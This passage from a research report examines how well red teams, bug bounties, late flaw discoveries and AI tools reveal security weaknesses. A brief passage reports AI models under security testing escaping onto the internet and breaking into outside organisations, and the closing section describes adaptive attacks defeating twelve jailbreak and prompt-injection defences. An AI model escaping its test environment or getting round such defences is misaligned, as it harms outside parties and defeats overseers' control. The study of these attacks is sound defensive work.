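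At one point the trusted agents and the red team agreed that the defenders should stop blocking activity and only watch and report. This was a sensible way to learn more, but it makes the result harder to interpret, because the red team might have reached less if the defenders had kept removing it.

The staged events at the end were almost the same as in the first exercise. CISA again mentions 13 in its text but lists 12 in its table, probably because the table combines two that the earlier one listed separately. Only two drew no reaction, compared with ten before. Four more drew only an automatic response, such as antivirus software deleting a file. An alert for new administrator accounts failed because someone had switched it off, but it worked when the team repeated the test with the alert on. These defenders seem to have been more responsive than those at the first organisation, but they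 had also spent weeks hunting for a team they knew was there.

### How many of the failures were blind spots

The table sorts eleven of the main failures from the three exercises.

| Advisory | Failure | What lay behind it | Kind of finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Detection tools missed nearly everything the team did | The organisation had the tools but had not tuned them to recognise such activity | Failed control |
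| February 2023 | A crucial account kept one password for over ten years | Microsoft publishes guidance on changing it | Unrepaired flaw |
| February 2023 | Device-management software gave access to protected workstations | Nobody monitored it; CISA does not report why | Possibly an unmodelled route |
| July 2024 | A web server had a published vulnerability | The agency had not installed the fix | Unrepaired flaw |
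| July 2024 | Nobody acted on alerts from protective software | Reading them was not always part of the daily routine | Failed control |
| July 2024 | Analysts relied on file dates that the team had altered | They had not considered tampering | Unmodelled route |
| July 2024 | The team entered another organisation through a trusted connection | CISA says that audits rarely test such paths | Unmodelled route or accepted risk |
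| November 2024 | A web server ran outdated software | Management accepted the risk, and a later filter blocked nothing | Accepted risk, then failed control |
| November 2024 | An earlier tester's web shell was still on the server | The defenders did not know about it | Unmodelled route |
| November 2024 | Any administrator of one machine could read hundreds of users' files | The organisation had turned off a protection so that old systems would work | Probably an accepted risk |
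| November 2024 | An alert for new administrator accounts did not appear | Someone had switched it off | Failed control |

Two of the eleven events are fairly clear blind spots, and two more may be. The proportion means little, since it depends on how the events are divided up. Still, the red teams' success depended little on blind spots. The altered file dates helped the team stay hidden, but it was already inside the agency by then. The team did get in through the web shell, but an outsider had already got in through outdated software on the same server, so the team could probably have entered without the web shell.

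The two infrastructure operators shared some well-known weaknesses, which an organisation can fix without anticipating any new attack. Both used a version of Windows Server that, by default, lets ordinary users see who administers a machine. Microsoft changed this default in the 2016 version. Both had also left on a setting that makes a computer store the login credentials of everyone who connects to it, on 52 machines at one organisation and 42 at the other. CISA considers the setting unnecessary on many of these machines.

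Three exercises are too few to show how often red teams succeed, and these three are not a random sample. CISA publishes advisories to teach other organisations, and an exercise in which the red team failed would teach them little. But two of the three organisations volunteered, and organisations that ask for a red team probably take security more seriously than most. CISA says its teams take over the central login system in most engagements and rarely meet defenders who can quickly secure and monitor it, but it gives no figures.

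### The Pentagon's yearly assessments

A long series of exercises should be better for estimating a rate. The US Defense Department's test office (DOT&E) has assessed the department's networks since fiscal year 2003 by sending red teams into major military exercises. In fiscal 2023 it covered nine combatant commands and four armed services. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* reports that the outer defences were effective at most of them, but that red teams were "generally successful" once inside. CISA's first organisation showed the same pattern on a much smaller scale.

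DOT&E has published the number of assessments for some years, but not the number in which the red team succeeded. It reported 45 assessments for fiscal 2021, in its *Cyber Assessment Program*, and 49 for fiscal 2022. The detailed report on each command is classified. "Generally successful" could mean 60% of attempts or 95%, and DOT&E does not say what counts as an attempt.

The published trend is vague for the same reason. In fiscal 2018, DOT&E wrote that red teams were having trouble more often in getting or keeping access, though it did not think defenders were improving faster than their likely enemies. Five years later, DOT&E again reported that defenders were stopping more red teams before they achieved their aims. It added that commands almost always do better when a team returns, as one would hope, since each assessment ends with recommendations.

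But the red teams had changed too, losing many of their most experienced members over several years, and they were short of people and money. In fiscal 2022 DOT&E described their ability to imitate a hostile state as limited. If a weaker team fails more often, the defenders may not have improved. Even if DOT&E published a success rate for these exercises, it would have the same problem, because it would depend on the strength of both the defenders and the attackers.

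What a red team finds probably also depends on how much time it has. An ordinary exercise gives it one or two weeks. DOT&E also runs longer operations, in which teams study a network and then hand over any access they have gained to the team in the exercise. It expects these operations to find subtle weaknesses that a short test would miss, and believes that a persistent enemy is very likely to get through any outer defence eventually. CISA's exercises are consistent with this. The first team had a plan but ran out of time to carry it out. The second had five undisturbed months and took over nearly everything it tried to.

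The 2018 report also stated that the assessments kept finding "previously undetected vulnerabilities". These may have been missed instances of familiar flaws rather than blind spots. The radio attacks in fiscal 2023 are a better candidate. DOT&E found that relatively simple ones, in which a transmission carries malicious data into a military system, caused critical disruption to missions. It urged the department to account for them in its future strategies, budgets and tests, which suggests that the department's plans had largely left them out. But DOT&E had already warned about radio attacks in its report for the previous year, so at least some people in the department had foreseen them before the 2023 tests. Any command that had read the warning and done nothing was accepting a known risk.

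### AI agents in Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had found a way into the business systems of the AI company Anthropic. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, reported that the agents got in through third-party software in less than 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had gained limited access to its sales, human resources and IT systems, according to Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*.

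The material they reached included meeting notes, internal messages and details of pay and job offers, according to the summary in AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic said they had not reached its source code, its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or customers' conversations with its AI, Claude. It also said its monitoring had picked up some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off the access the same day.

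The case is good evidence that AI agents can find a way into a leading technology company quickly, but much weaker evidence of a blind spot. Companies know that their suppliers' software can let intruders in, and Anthropic may have foreseen this route and guarded it badly, or decided that the risk was tolerable. The 12 hours are not comparable with CISA's three or eight months, which include the time the teams spent exploring, hiding and provoking a response. A single published success also does not show how often Cathedral's agents succeed. They may have failed against other companies, and a startup that sells security has little reason to advertise that.

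Lowenstein's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* describes a different kind of failure, which Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. AI models undergoing security tests got out onto the internet and broke into three outside organisations. Nobody had planned for the system under test to be the attacker.

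## Bug bounties and open invitations to attack

Companies have normally tested a product themselves before they open a bug bounty, so a valid report from outside describes something their staff missed, had decided to accept or had not yet fixed. Bounties produce hundreds of these reports, far more data than the few red-team exercises CISA has described in detail. But the published totals depend on which reports the company chooses to count.

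### Which reports count

The open-source program curl, which transfers data over the internet, is a useful example because its developers publish a lot about the reports they receive. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, estimates that it has about thirty billion installations. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg (2025) explained how a team of seven experienced developers judges each report and quickly dismisses most of them. The team moves reports of ordinary bugs with no effect on security to the public bug list. If a report seems sound, the team tests it, agrees a severity rating with the reporter and works out a fix. A confirmed flaw gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. By September 2025 curl had received almost 600 reports in a little over six years, and only a small fraction were valid.

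Duplicate reports also change the count. If ten people report the same flaw, the owner normally pays the first and counts one flaw. This is sensible, but it discards useful information, because a hostile attacker would probably also find a flaw that ten people found independently. A report may also duplicate an entry on the owner's private repair list, in which case the flaw is not a blind spot because the owner already knew about it but had not repaired it.

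A flaw's severity depends partly on the rest of the product. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) found far more critical flaws in Firefox than in Chrome, and attributed the difference to how the two browsers were built.

The programme's rules can affect the count in less obvious ways. In 2024 Google told Chrome hunters that it was unlikely to pay for bugs in code seven days old or less, because its own tools had often found them already. The rule is fair, but it removes from the count many flaws that insiders and outsiders would both have found, so the two groups look more different than they are.

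### Outsiders against insiders

Finifter and colleagues studied about three years of bounties for Chrome and Firefox. Google paid 501 bounties for Chrome, totaling about $580,000, and Mozilla paid 190 for Firefox, totaling about $570,000. These reports accounted for 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Both browsers had their own security teams, so outsiders were finding many vulnerabilities that insiders had missed or had not found first.

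The researchers also compared the crowd with the most productive insider at each company, apparently using a narrower count of bounties. According to Network Computing, outsiders earned 371 bounties for Chrome, while the best insider found 263 flaws. For Firefox the figures were 148 and 48. The rewards cost $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, and the researchers put the cost of one developer on a browser security team at about $500 a day. Each company therefore got more flaws from the crowd than from its best employee, for roughly the price of one employee. That price covers only the rewards, not the work of reading the reports.

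The 28% and 24% are not reliable measures of the browser makers' blind spots, because many of these flaws may have been further examples of familiar mistakes. The percentages also exclude flaws that neither group found.

Sridhar and Ng (2021) analysed a large private dataset and found evidence that bounties are cost-effective for companies of all types. Ng worked for HackerOne, which runs bounties for other organisations, and other researchers cannot easily check the data because it is private.

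### New hunters or more effort

In both browser programmes, most people who received a reward received only one. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, found a similar limit on individual hunters in 35 public programmes on HackerOne. The number of flaws found was proportional to the number of hunters raised to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many hunters would have about 2.1 times as many finds. If all the hunters had searched in the same way, they would have kept finding the same flaws and the total would have levelled off.

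The probability of a hunter making a k-th find in the same programme fell as k^−1.85. Later finds tended to pay more, so the hunter's total reward rose as k^1.40. Multiplying the two gives an expected payoff proportional to k^−0.45, which by the tenth find is only about a third of what it was at the first. The same calculation across all programmes gives a payoff that rises slowly, as k^0.19. A hunter therefore does better by moving to another programme than by continuing to search the same one.

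Maillart and colleagues conclude that each hunter has particular skills and a particular way of thinking, and soon runs out of bugs they can find with them. They recommend that programmes focus on recruiting new hunters rather than keeping those who have already done well. The federal agency in CISA's second exercise had instead practised against the same red team every time.

The growth in finds is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Maillart and colleagues worked from records of rewards, so they apparently counted only hunters who had found something, and a larger number of successful hunters necessarily means more finds. Programmes with more flaws or better pay also attract more people. An organisation that doubled its hunters might find much less than twice as many flaws. The fall in each hunter's finds is better evidence, although hunters who got bored or had a better offer elsewhere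 would produce the same pattern. The researchers had no data on how long anyone had searched.

### Washington's voting trial

In 2010, election officials in Washington, D.C. planned to let overseas voters return their ballots through a website. Before using it in the November election, the officials held a mock election and invited anyone to attack it. *Attacking the Washington, D.C. Internet Voting System* (Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues, 2012) reports that a University of Michigan team gained near-complete control of the election server within 48 hours of the system going live. The team changed every vote and could tell how almost everyone had voted.

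They also altered the page that thanked people for voting so that it played their university's fight song. The officials took the servers down about 36 hours later, after noticing the attack only because someone on a mailing list asked what song the site played after people voted. Until then, the team had been watching the staff through two server-room webcams that had no password, and had seen only relaxed people at work. The officials later confirmed that they could not see the attack in their intrusion detection system's logs. They abandoned their plan to accept ballots through the website that November.

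Most of the weaknesses were familiar. The team got control through a mistake in one line of code. The makers of a widely used software component had fixed a very similar mistake that April, but the voting system's developers seem to have written their own cut-down version of the component, without the fix. The team logged in to another device with the factory password, which was in the online manual. Wolchok and colleagues write that the intrusion detection system had a large "blind spot", since it could not read the encrypted traffic that carried the attack. But the officials had installed it to catch intruders, so this was a control that failed.

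A 937-page file that the team found on the server is more likely to have been a route the officials had not considered. Someone had apparently uploaded it to test how the software handled errors. It contained the letters to all the registered voters, with their login details for the real election, which was days away. An intruder could have used these details to vote in those people's names, and the officials could not have mailed new ones in time. The officials had surely considered stolen logins, but probably nobody had asked what their own testers were leaving on the server. A test had created a new way to attack the system, as with the web shell at CISA's third organisation.

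The officials announced the trial's start date only three days ahead, and it was unclear what legal protection testers had. In the server's logs, the Michigan team saw only a handful of attack attempts by anyone else, all simple and unsuccessful. If the team had not taken part, the officials might have reported that they had challenged the public to break into the system and that nobody had managed it.

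### The Pentagon's first bounty

The US Defense Department had no such trouble finding attackers when it ran the federal government's first bug bounty, which opened five public websites to registered bug hunters from 18 April to 12 May 2016. According to the department's *"Hack the Pentagon" Fact Sheet* (2016), 1,410 people took part and the first report arrived after 13 minutes. HackerOne's *Hack the Pentagon* adds that nearly 200 had arrived within six hours. The department received 1,189 reports in all and judged 138 of them, or about 12%, to be valid and unique. The fact sheet does not show how many of the other 1,051 were duplicates and how many were invalid.

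Only 250 of the participants reported anything. The programme cost the department $150,000, or about $1,090 per flaw, and about half of the money went to the hunters.

*Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*, by the government's own digital team, USDS, states that the department's earlier penetration tests had found none of the 138 flaws. If so, hired testers had left many flaws for others to find. But USDS does not say when those tests took place or what they covered, and the sites may have changed since. The 250 people who sent in reports also probably far outnumbered any team the department would have hired. The department estimated that a comparable audit by an outside firm would have cost more than $1 million, which suggests that the earlier tests were less thorough, unless it had spent that much on them.

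The department had not known about these 138 flaws. Neither account describes their type or severity, so readers cannot tell how many were blind spots.

### AI-written reports

Hunters can now use AI to search for flaws and write up the results, which has changed the number and quality of reports. curl's bounty began in April 2019 and led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, for which hunters received over $100,000. For years, according to Stenberg, more than 15% of reports turned out to be real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, largely because people were sending in reports that AI had invented. In his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg describes one that named a nonexistent function and a crash that never happened. The developers stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, hoping to remove the incentive to send invented ones.

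The invented reports mostly stopped, but from about March accurate ones arrived in greater numbers than before. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of a post by Stenberg, says the share of reports that are confirmed has returned to about 15–16%, and that nearly every report shows signs of AI assistance.

| When | Reports to curl | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | One or two a week in 2024 | Above 15% |
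| 2025 | Three or four a week by September | Below 5% |
| Spring 2026 | More than one a day | About 15–16% |
| November 2026, one scan by Anthropic | 45 at once | 11% |

On these figures, confirmed flaws rose from at most about one every six weeks in 2025 to about one a week in spring 2026. The hunters had better tools and were finding flaws that mostly predated the increase, since the code can hardly have become six times worse in a few months.

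They were also searching code that people had already examined unusually closely. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that engineers at the security company Aisle used AI tools to find 35 published vulnerabilities in curl in about a year, more than any other person or group had found. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model that helped Mozilla find 271 flaws in Firefox, found only one minor vulnerability when it first scanned curl. That nearly clean result was a poor guide to how many vulnerabilities remained, since curl's release of 14 October 2026 fixed 22, including one that Stenberg called "rather significant".

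AI tools still have trouble telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes 45 claimed vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanning service sent to curl in November 2026. The developers confirmed five, all of low severity. They judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs at all. The remaining report was so mistaken that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. The claims overstated the number of vulnerabilities ninefold, but most of the findings were real faults that deserved fixing.

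Some companies that still pay for reports have had a worse experience. *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) reported in August that Apple had limited the number of reports a hunter could have open after a flood of unchecked AI findings. In October Google stopped taking reports of product flaws in its bounty for open-source software because invalid AI-generated ones had overwhelmed its reviewers, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). Google had complained of invented and trivial bugs as early as March, though it also praised AI's potential for security. Payment may explain the difference from curl, since it gives people a reason to send in anything that might earn money. But curl's developers also had years of practice rejecting bad reports, and neither Apple nor Google seems to have published what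 share of the reports it received were valid.

Good reports can overwhelm a team too. In late October the curl project was receiving about ten a day, and its developers decided to handle all but the most serious in public so that more people could help. Stenberg (2026) called this a survival strategy in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*.

Stenberg also mentions in his slides that several people often run the same tools and report the same flaw. Maillart and colleagues argued that a crowd succeeds because its members think differently. If a thousand hunters all rely on the same model, their approaches may vary much less, and most of them will probably miss whatever the model tends to miss.

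### Where hunters look

Hunters go where they expect money or recognition. Maillart and colleagues found that existing programmes received fewer reports in months when more new ones opened, about 1.2 fewer per launch in their simplest model. More popular organisations received more reports, and a rare or critical find can establish a hunter's career. The hope of payment also affects how hunters describe what they find. In a talk reported by LWN, Stenberg said it leads reporters to label everything critical.

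Bug bounties draw less attention to less glamorous weaknesses, such as poor detection of intruders. A hunter who proves that a website has a hole normally stops there and claims the reward, so a bounty seldom tests whether anyone would have noticed an intruder. The organisations in CISA's exercises did worst at detection. The Washington trial did test it, but only because the Michigan team chose to stay and see how long it would take to be noticed.

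Scope rules can prevent a flaw from being found. The Michigan team also got into several network switches and routers, which the officials said afterwards had never been part of the trial. The equipment was only in the same building as the voting servers, but the city was about to install it in the network that would carry real votes. A hunter who kept to the officials' idea of the trial would not have tested it. AI developers that offer bounties for jailbreaks face the same difficulty, because hunters have little reason to look for kinds of misuse that the rules leave out.

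A fall in reports is also hard to interpret. Across the 35 HackerOne programmes, finds declined with time since launch, t, as t^−0.4. At that rate, a programme would get about a fifth as many finds per week after a year as in its first week. The easy flaws may have been found by then, but many of the hunters have also left. Reports to curl largely stopped in February 2026, just after it ended payments, but by late May its developers had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, a record number at the time.

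## Flaws found years after release

When someone finds a ten-year-old flaw in a program, everyone who examined that code earlier either missed it or kept quiet about it. The code has stayed the same while the searchers and their tools have changed, so flaws found late give a rough idea of how incomplete the earlier searches were. The idea is rough because nobody controls who searches released software, where they look or how hard. But there are thousands of cases to study, many more than any of the experiments could offer.

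### How long flaws survive

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimates the lifetimes of about 5,400 published flaws in 11 open-source projects, measured from the code change that first contributed to a flaw to the one that finished fixing it. The average lifetime was 1,501 days, or about four years, and the median was nearly three years.

For 1,171 of the flaws, other researchers or the projects' maintainers had already traced the origin by hand. The team estimated the origin of the rest automatically from each project's record of changes. When they tested this method on flaws whose origin they knew, individual estimates were often wrong by years, but the errors mostly cancelled out and the average was only about four months too long.

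Flaws lasted about two years on average in Chromium, the open-source code behind Google's Chrome browser, nearly four in Firefox, nearly five in the Linux kernel and seven in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. These figures don't show which project had the best searchers, because lifetimes were closely related to the age of a project's code, and a project that often rewrites its code also destroys flaws that nobody has found. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the RAND Corporation, describes flaws that disappeared this way. Nobody published or deliberately repaired them, so these averages don't include them.

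The lifetimes closely followed an exponential distribution, except for the oldest 2% or so. Anderson assumed the same distribution for the time it takes to find a bug. Under this distribution, a flaw's age doesn't affect its chance of being repaired within the next year. With an average lifetime of 1,501 days, that chance is 1 − e^(−365/1501), or about 22%, whether the flaw is a month old or eight years old. If searchers had found the easy flaws early and left only the hard ones, the chance should have fallen with age. Perhaps new people and new tools arrived fast enough to make up for the difficulty. The calculation leaves out flaws that were still hidden when the researchers collected their data, so the true average lifetime is probably longer.

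Alexopoulos and colleagues may also have overestimated how long flaws stay in the code. According to *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, creating a flaw takes at least four code changes on average. Alexopoulos and colleagues started counting at the earliest change, when the code may not yet have been dangerous.

The average age of the flaws that developers fixed rose by about 43 days with each calendar year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think it more likely that developers were adding flaws at least about as fast as they removed them than that they were clearing a backlog. A Linux developer had given the second explanation in 2010, saying that new tools were turning up ancient flaws and developers were fixing flaws faster than they created them. If so, the distribution of lifetimes should have changed shape as the backlog shrank, but it stayed exponential and only the average grew.

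If a whole project had a blind spot for one kind of flaw, that kind should survive much longer than the others. The researchers compared six broad categories of flaw and found no significant difference in lifetime within Linux, Chromium or Firefox. When projects were combined, the category averages ranged from 1,346 to 1,761 days, but only because some categories are more common in projects where every kind of flaw lasts longer. The categories are too broad to rule out a neglected kind of flaw inside one of them. Still, the result resembles that of Scandariato's students, who missed a great many threats without regularly forgetting any particular one.

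Better tools had no obvious effect either. Fuzzers, which feed a program malformed inputs to make it crash, came into wide use in open-source projects around 2016 and are well suited to finding memory errors. The researchers expected many very old flaws to be found at first, and lifetimes to fall afterward. In Linux they saw neither, and the lifetimes of memory flaws followed much the same trend as those of other flaws.

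### Whether the old flaws run out

If searching for flaws works, people should eventually find fewer of them in code that doesn't change. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla doubted that this happens, because the data could not rule out that people keep finding flaws at a constant rate for years. Ozment and Schechter responded in 2006 with *Milk or Wine*, a study of the operating system OpenBSD, which they chose because its developers had long prioritized security. If OpenBSD's old flaws were not running out, those of less careful projects presumably weren't either.

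The 2006 paper "Milk or Wine: Does Software Security Improve with Age?" examined flaws in the OpenBSD operating system, using the version released in May 1998 as a baseline. The researchers traced each flaw reported over the next seven and a half years back through earlier versions by hand to find where it began. Of the 140 flaws, 87 (62%) were already in the baseline. At least 61% of the code had not changed since then, so the old code seems to have produced most of the flaws mainly because there was so much of it. Shortly before the baseline version, the developers had repaired numerous flaws during an extensive security audit, which probably missed most of the 87.

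Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a slow but statistically significant decline. Finding the first half of the known old flaws took more than two and a half years, and one model that fitted the data implied that about a third of the old flaws were still undiscovered when the study ended.

The decline does not prove that undiscovered flaws were running out. Ozment and Schechter had no record of how many people were looking or how skilled they were, and some may have moved on to newer code. The next version, which added encryption and key-exchange software, had nearly four times as many reported flaws per line of new code as the baseline. The researchers suspect that such code attracts extra attention. They also had to count several secret flaws as one when an outside supplier fixed them together, which may have made the decline look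 steeper than it was.

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. They concluded that both had become less vulnerable, although today's developers do not necessarily write safer code. Developers of the two projects tended to make similar mistakes. The improvement is compatible with the rising flaw lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues found, since people can slowly run out of flaws to find in a fixed body of old code while developers add new ones elsewhere.

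### When separate people find the same flaw

The rediscovery rate, which is how often people independently find the same flaw, is another clue to how many flaws remain. Suppose a program has 200 flaws, all equally easy to find, and two people working separately find 100 each. They will have about 50 in common. If the program has 10,000 flaws, they will have about one in common. A lower rediscovery rate therefore suggests that more flaws remain undiscovered.

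Some flaws are easier to find than others, and people tend to notice the same conspicuous ones. This increases the overlap between their findings and makes the total number of flaws look smaller than it is. The overlap is smaller when people use different methods, as it was among the four methods used to test OpenMRS, and this makes the total look larger.

In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris counted the flaws that at least two parties had separately reported before a fix became public. They included only high- and critical-severity flaws, except in OpenSSL, where they also included medium-severity ones.

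| Software | Years | Flaws | Reported by more than one party | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These rates are probably too low. People have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is public, so in some open-source projects the window for a second report may be only a week. The records are also incomplete. Heartbleed, a severe flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until two groups independently found it within days of each other in 2014. OpenSSL's records credit only one of them, so Heartbleed is not one of the two duplicates in the table.

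The rate also depends on what counts as a duplicate. In an earlier version of their paper, Herr and colleagues put the rates for Chrome and Firefox about three percentage points higher because they counted some repeat reports from the same person or from Google's own automatic tester. Finifter and colleagues found a mean rate of only 4.6% for Chrome.

In both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within about a month of the first report. When two people find a years-old flaw in the same month, something may have drawn them both to it, such as a new tool or someone else's success in the same part of the program. Several of the Android duplicates are in Stagefright, a media-handling component in which researchers had announced a serious flaw at a 2015 security conference. Finds like these are not fully independent, so they make the number of undiscovered flaws look smaller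 than it is. However, the gaps between reports are short partly because people stop reporting a flaw once a fix is public.

Ablon and Bogart had much rarer data, a private group's collection of more than 200 exploits covering 2002 to 2016. The exploits were for flaws that had no public fix when the group found them. Ablon and Bogart measured how often someone else found and disclosed a flaw that the group was keeping secret. This happened to about 5.8% of these flaws in a typical year, less than 1% in a typical 90-day period, and 40% over the whole 14 years.

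The flaws stayed unknown to the public for an average of 6.9 years after the group found them. A quarter became public within about 18 months, while another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. This is better evidence of incomplete searching than the four-year lifetimes of flaws in open-source code. Those flaws may have survived because nobody could have found them at the time. In the RAND data, a team had already found each flaw, so others either missed it for years or also found it and kept quiet.

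Herr and colleagues think the RAND rate is too low, but the two studies measured different things. Herr and colleagues compared people who report flaws to the software's maker, and these people often use similar tools. Ablon and Bogart, who did the RAND study, compared one private team with everyone who publishes flaws, and they suggest that private teams look for different flaws with different techniques. RAND's sample was also much smaller. It had usable dates for only about 127 flaws, mostly in closed-source software, and nobody else can check the data because they are secret.

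It is also uncertain whether a low rediscovery rate means that flaws are plentiful or that they are very hard to find, as Ablon and Bogart point out. Herr and colleagues mention a simulation in which the rate was 9% for immature software and under 1% for hardened software. If the rate depended only on the number of flaws, it should have been higher for hardened software, which presumably has fewer left. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) treats the rate as a measure of how difficult a flaw is to find, and concludes that discovering and patching flaws in Chromium and Firefox makes it harder for attackers to find one. A low rediscovery rate may therefore be good news, but the rate alone is not enough to tell.

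### Repairs that leave a related flaw

Some flaws are found late because an earlier repair was poor. After Google patched the original Stagefright flaw, many related flaws remained, and researchers later reported several of them more than once.

About a year after one Linux flaw appeared, developers tidying up the code removed it without recognising it as a security problem. Six months later they reintroduced it while adding a feature, then fixed it again within a month. Alexopoulos and colleagues count the whole period as one lifetime, because users who install only critical fixes would probably never have received the accidental repair.

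When an attacker exploits a close variant of a patched flaw, the cause is a failed control rather than a route the maker had not considered. The maker knew about the weakness and tried to fix it, but closed only the opening that someone had demonstrated. A count of newly discovered flaws will include these variants alongside flaws that nobody had come near before. The two kinds call for different remedies, since a more thorough repair would have prevented only the variants.

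### AI as the searcher

In ordinary software, nobody knows how many flaws a search has missed. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, partly avoided this problem in its AI Cyber Challenge by planting flaws for AI systems to find. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the August 2025 final. Systems from seven teams searched real open-source programs for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

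The scored programs contained 63 known flaws. The organisers wrote most of these by hand, basing them on past flaws, so that the AI could not have seen the answers in its training data. A few were real flaws found during the preparations.

Zhang and colleagues later ran ordinary fuzzing, without AI, to see which of the same 63 flaws were easy to find. It found 34 of them, 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The teams' systems together found 22 of the 29 that fuzzing missed, which Zhang and colleagues attribute largely to language models. The models could work out from the source code what kind of input a program would accept, whereas a fuzzer relies mostly on trial and error.

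For 15 of those 22 flaws, the organisers had given the systems a recent code change to examine, which narrowed the search. Many old flaws may survive because nobody has a reason to look closely at that part of the code. If so, an AI system that must search a whole program without a hint has a much harder task.

The systems also missed flaws that ordinary fuzzing could find, often for mundane reasons. One program took up about a terabyte of disk space, which probably brought some of the systems down. Another flaw appeared only on the second run of a test, so systems that ran the test once threw away a correct finding. Five flaws in a third program looked so similar that some systems treated them as duplicates. A low score in the competition may therefore be due to practical problems like these rather than to the AI's inability to recognise flaws.

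The systems also found 25 real flaws that nobody had planted, in 10 projects, and patched 12 of them. Every team found at least one. The systems' recall for real flaws is unknown because nobody has a complete list. The organisers modelled the planted flaws on old ones, so recall for those is weak evidence of how well the systems would handle new kinds of attack.

The AI also had trouble repairing flaws. Outside the competition, Zhang and colleagues had two AI coding agents write patches for the planted flaws. Human experts read the patches that had passed every automatic test and judged 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's to be wrong. Some patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others blocked only the path that the test had used. The two highest-scoring teams in the competition had lower error rates, 16% and 21%. Developers who accept such patches without reading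 them could leave many more flaws half-repaired, as happened with Stagefright.

Firefox was a much more mature target, and Claude Mythos Preview found 271 flaws there that Mozilla's staff, its bounty hunters and years of fuzzing had missed. But without a full list of Firefox's flaws, we can't tell whether the model found nearly all of them or only a small part. The same model's first scan of curl found almost no flaws, which is a reason for caution.

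### New kinds of flaw, or familiar ones in unexamined places

Nobody seems to have counted how many of the flaws found years after release involved new kinds of attack. Most of the evidence points to familiar kinds in places that no one had examined closely enough. This fits what Mozilla's engineers reported about the Firefox bugs, and the same kinds of mistake appear in both OpenBSD and Firefox. Many late finds are therefore probably missed instances of known kinds of flaw, as in Anderson's arithmetic, rather than blind spots.

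However, the lifetime studies could easily have missed new kinds of flaws. Alexopoulos and colleagues sorted flaws by their entries in a standard catalogue of weakness types, which grows as people discover new ones. A type that was new and surprising in 2008 would therefore look ordinary in a study from 2022.

Ozment and Schechter's counting rule can also hide a new class of flaw in the figures. Someone who discovers a new class, or a new way of finding flaws, may report several examples at once. To keep their data points independent, Ozment and Schechter counted closely related flaws found within a few days of each other as one. This was sensible for measuring a trend, but it gives the discovery of a new class of flaw the same weight as an ordinary bug.

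## AI defences tested again by attackers who know the defence

Companies seldom publish a figure for how well they expect their security to work, so a tester who breaks in cannot measure how wrong they were. Researchers who design defences for AI models attack those defences themselves and publish the success rate, which is usually close to zero. Other researchers can then attack the same defence knowing how it works, and the difference between the two rates is the designers' error. This difference is the closest thing in the public record to a direct measurement of how much defenders overrate their own work, although it does not explain why they do.

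### Twelve defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They chose well-known defences that covered a wide range of techniques. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the wording the model receives, for instance by repeating the user's request after any text from outside. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters, separate programs that look for malicious text. Data Sentinel and MELON run a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

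Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2% attack success rate on a public benchmark, and the new attacks reached 96% on a selection of cases from it. The attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel. PIGuard did best, but attacks still succeeded in up to 71% of cases.

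The benchmark, AgentDojo, simulates prompt injection against an AI agent doing office work and comes with a ready-made, fixed attack. The table compares this attack with an adaptive one for seven of the defences and two of the models behind them. The adaptive attack counted as a success if any of up to 800 tries worked, whereas the fixed attack apparently had one try per case.

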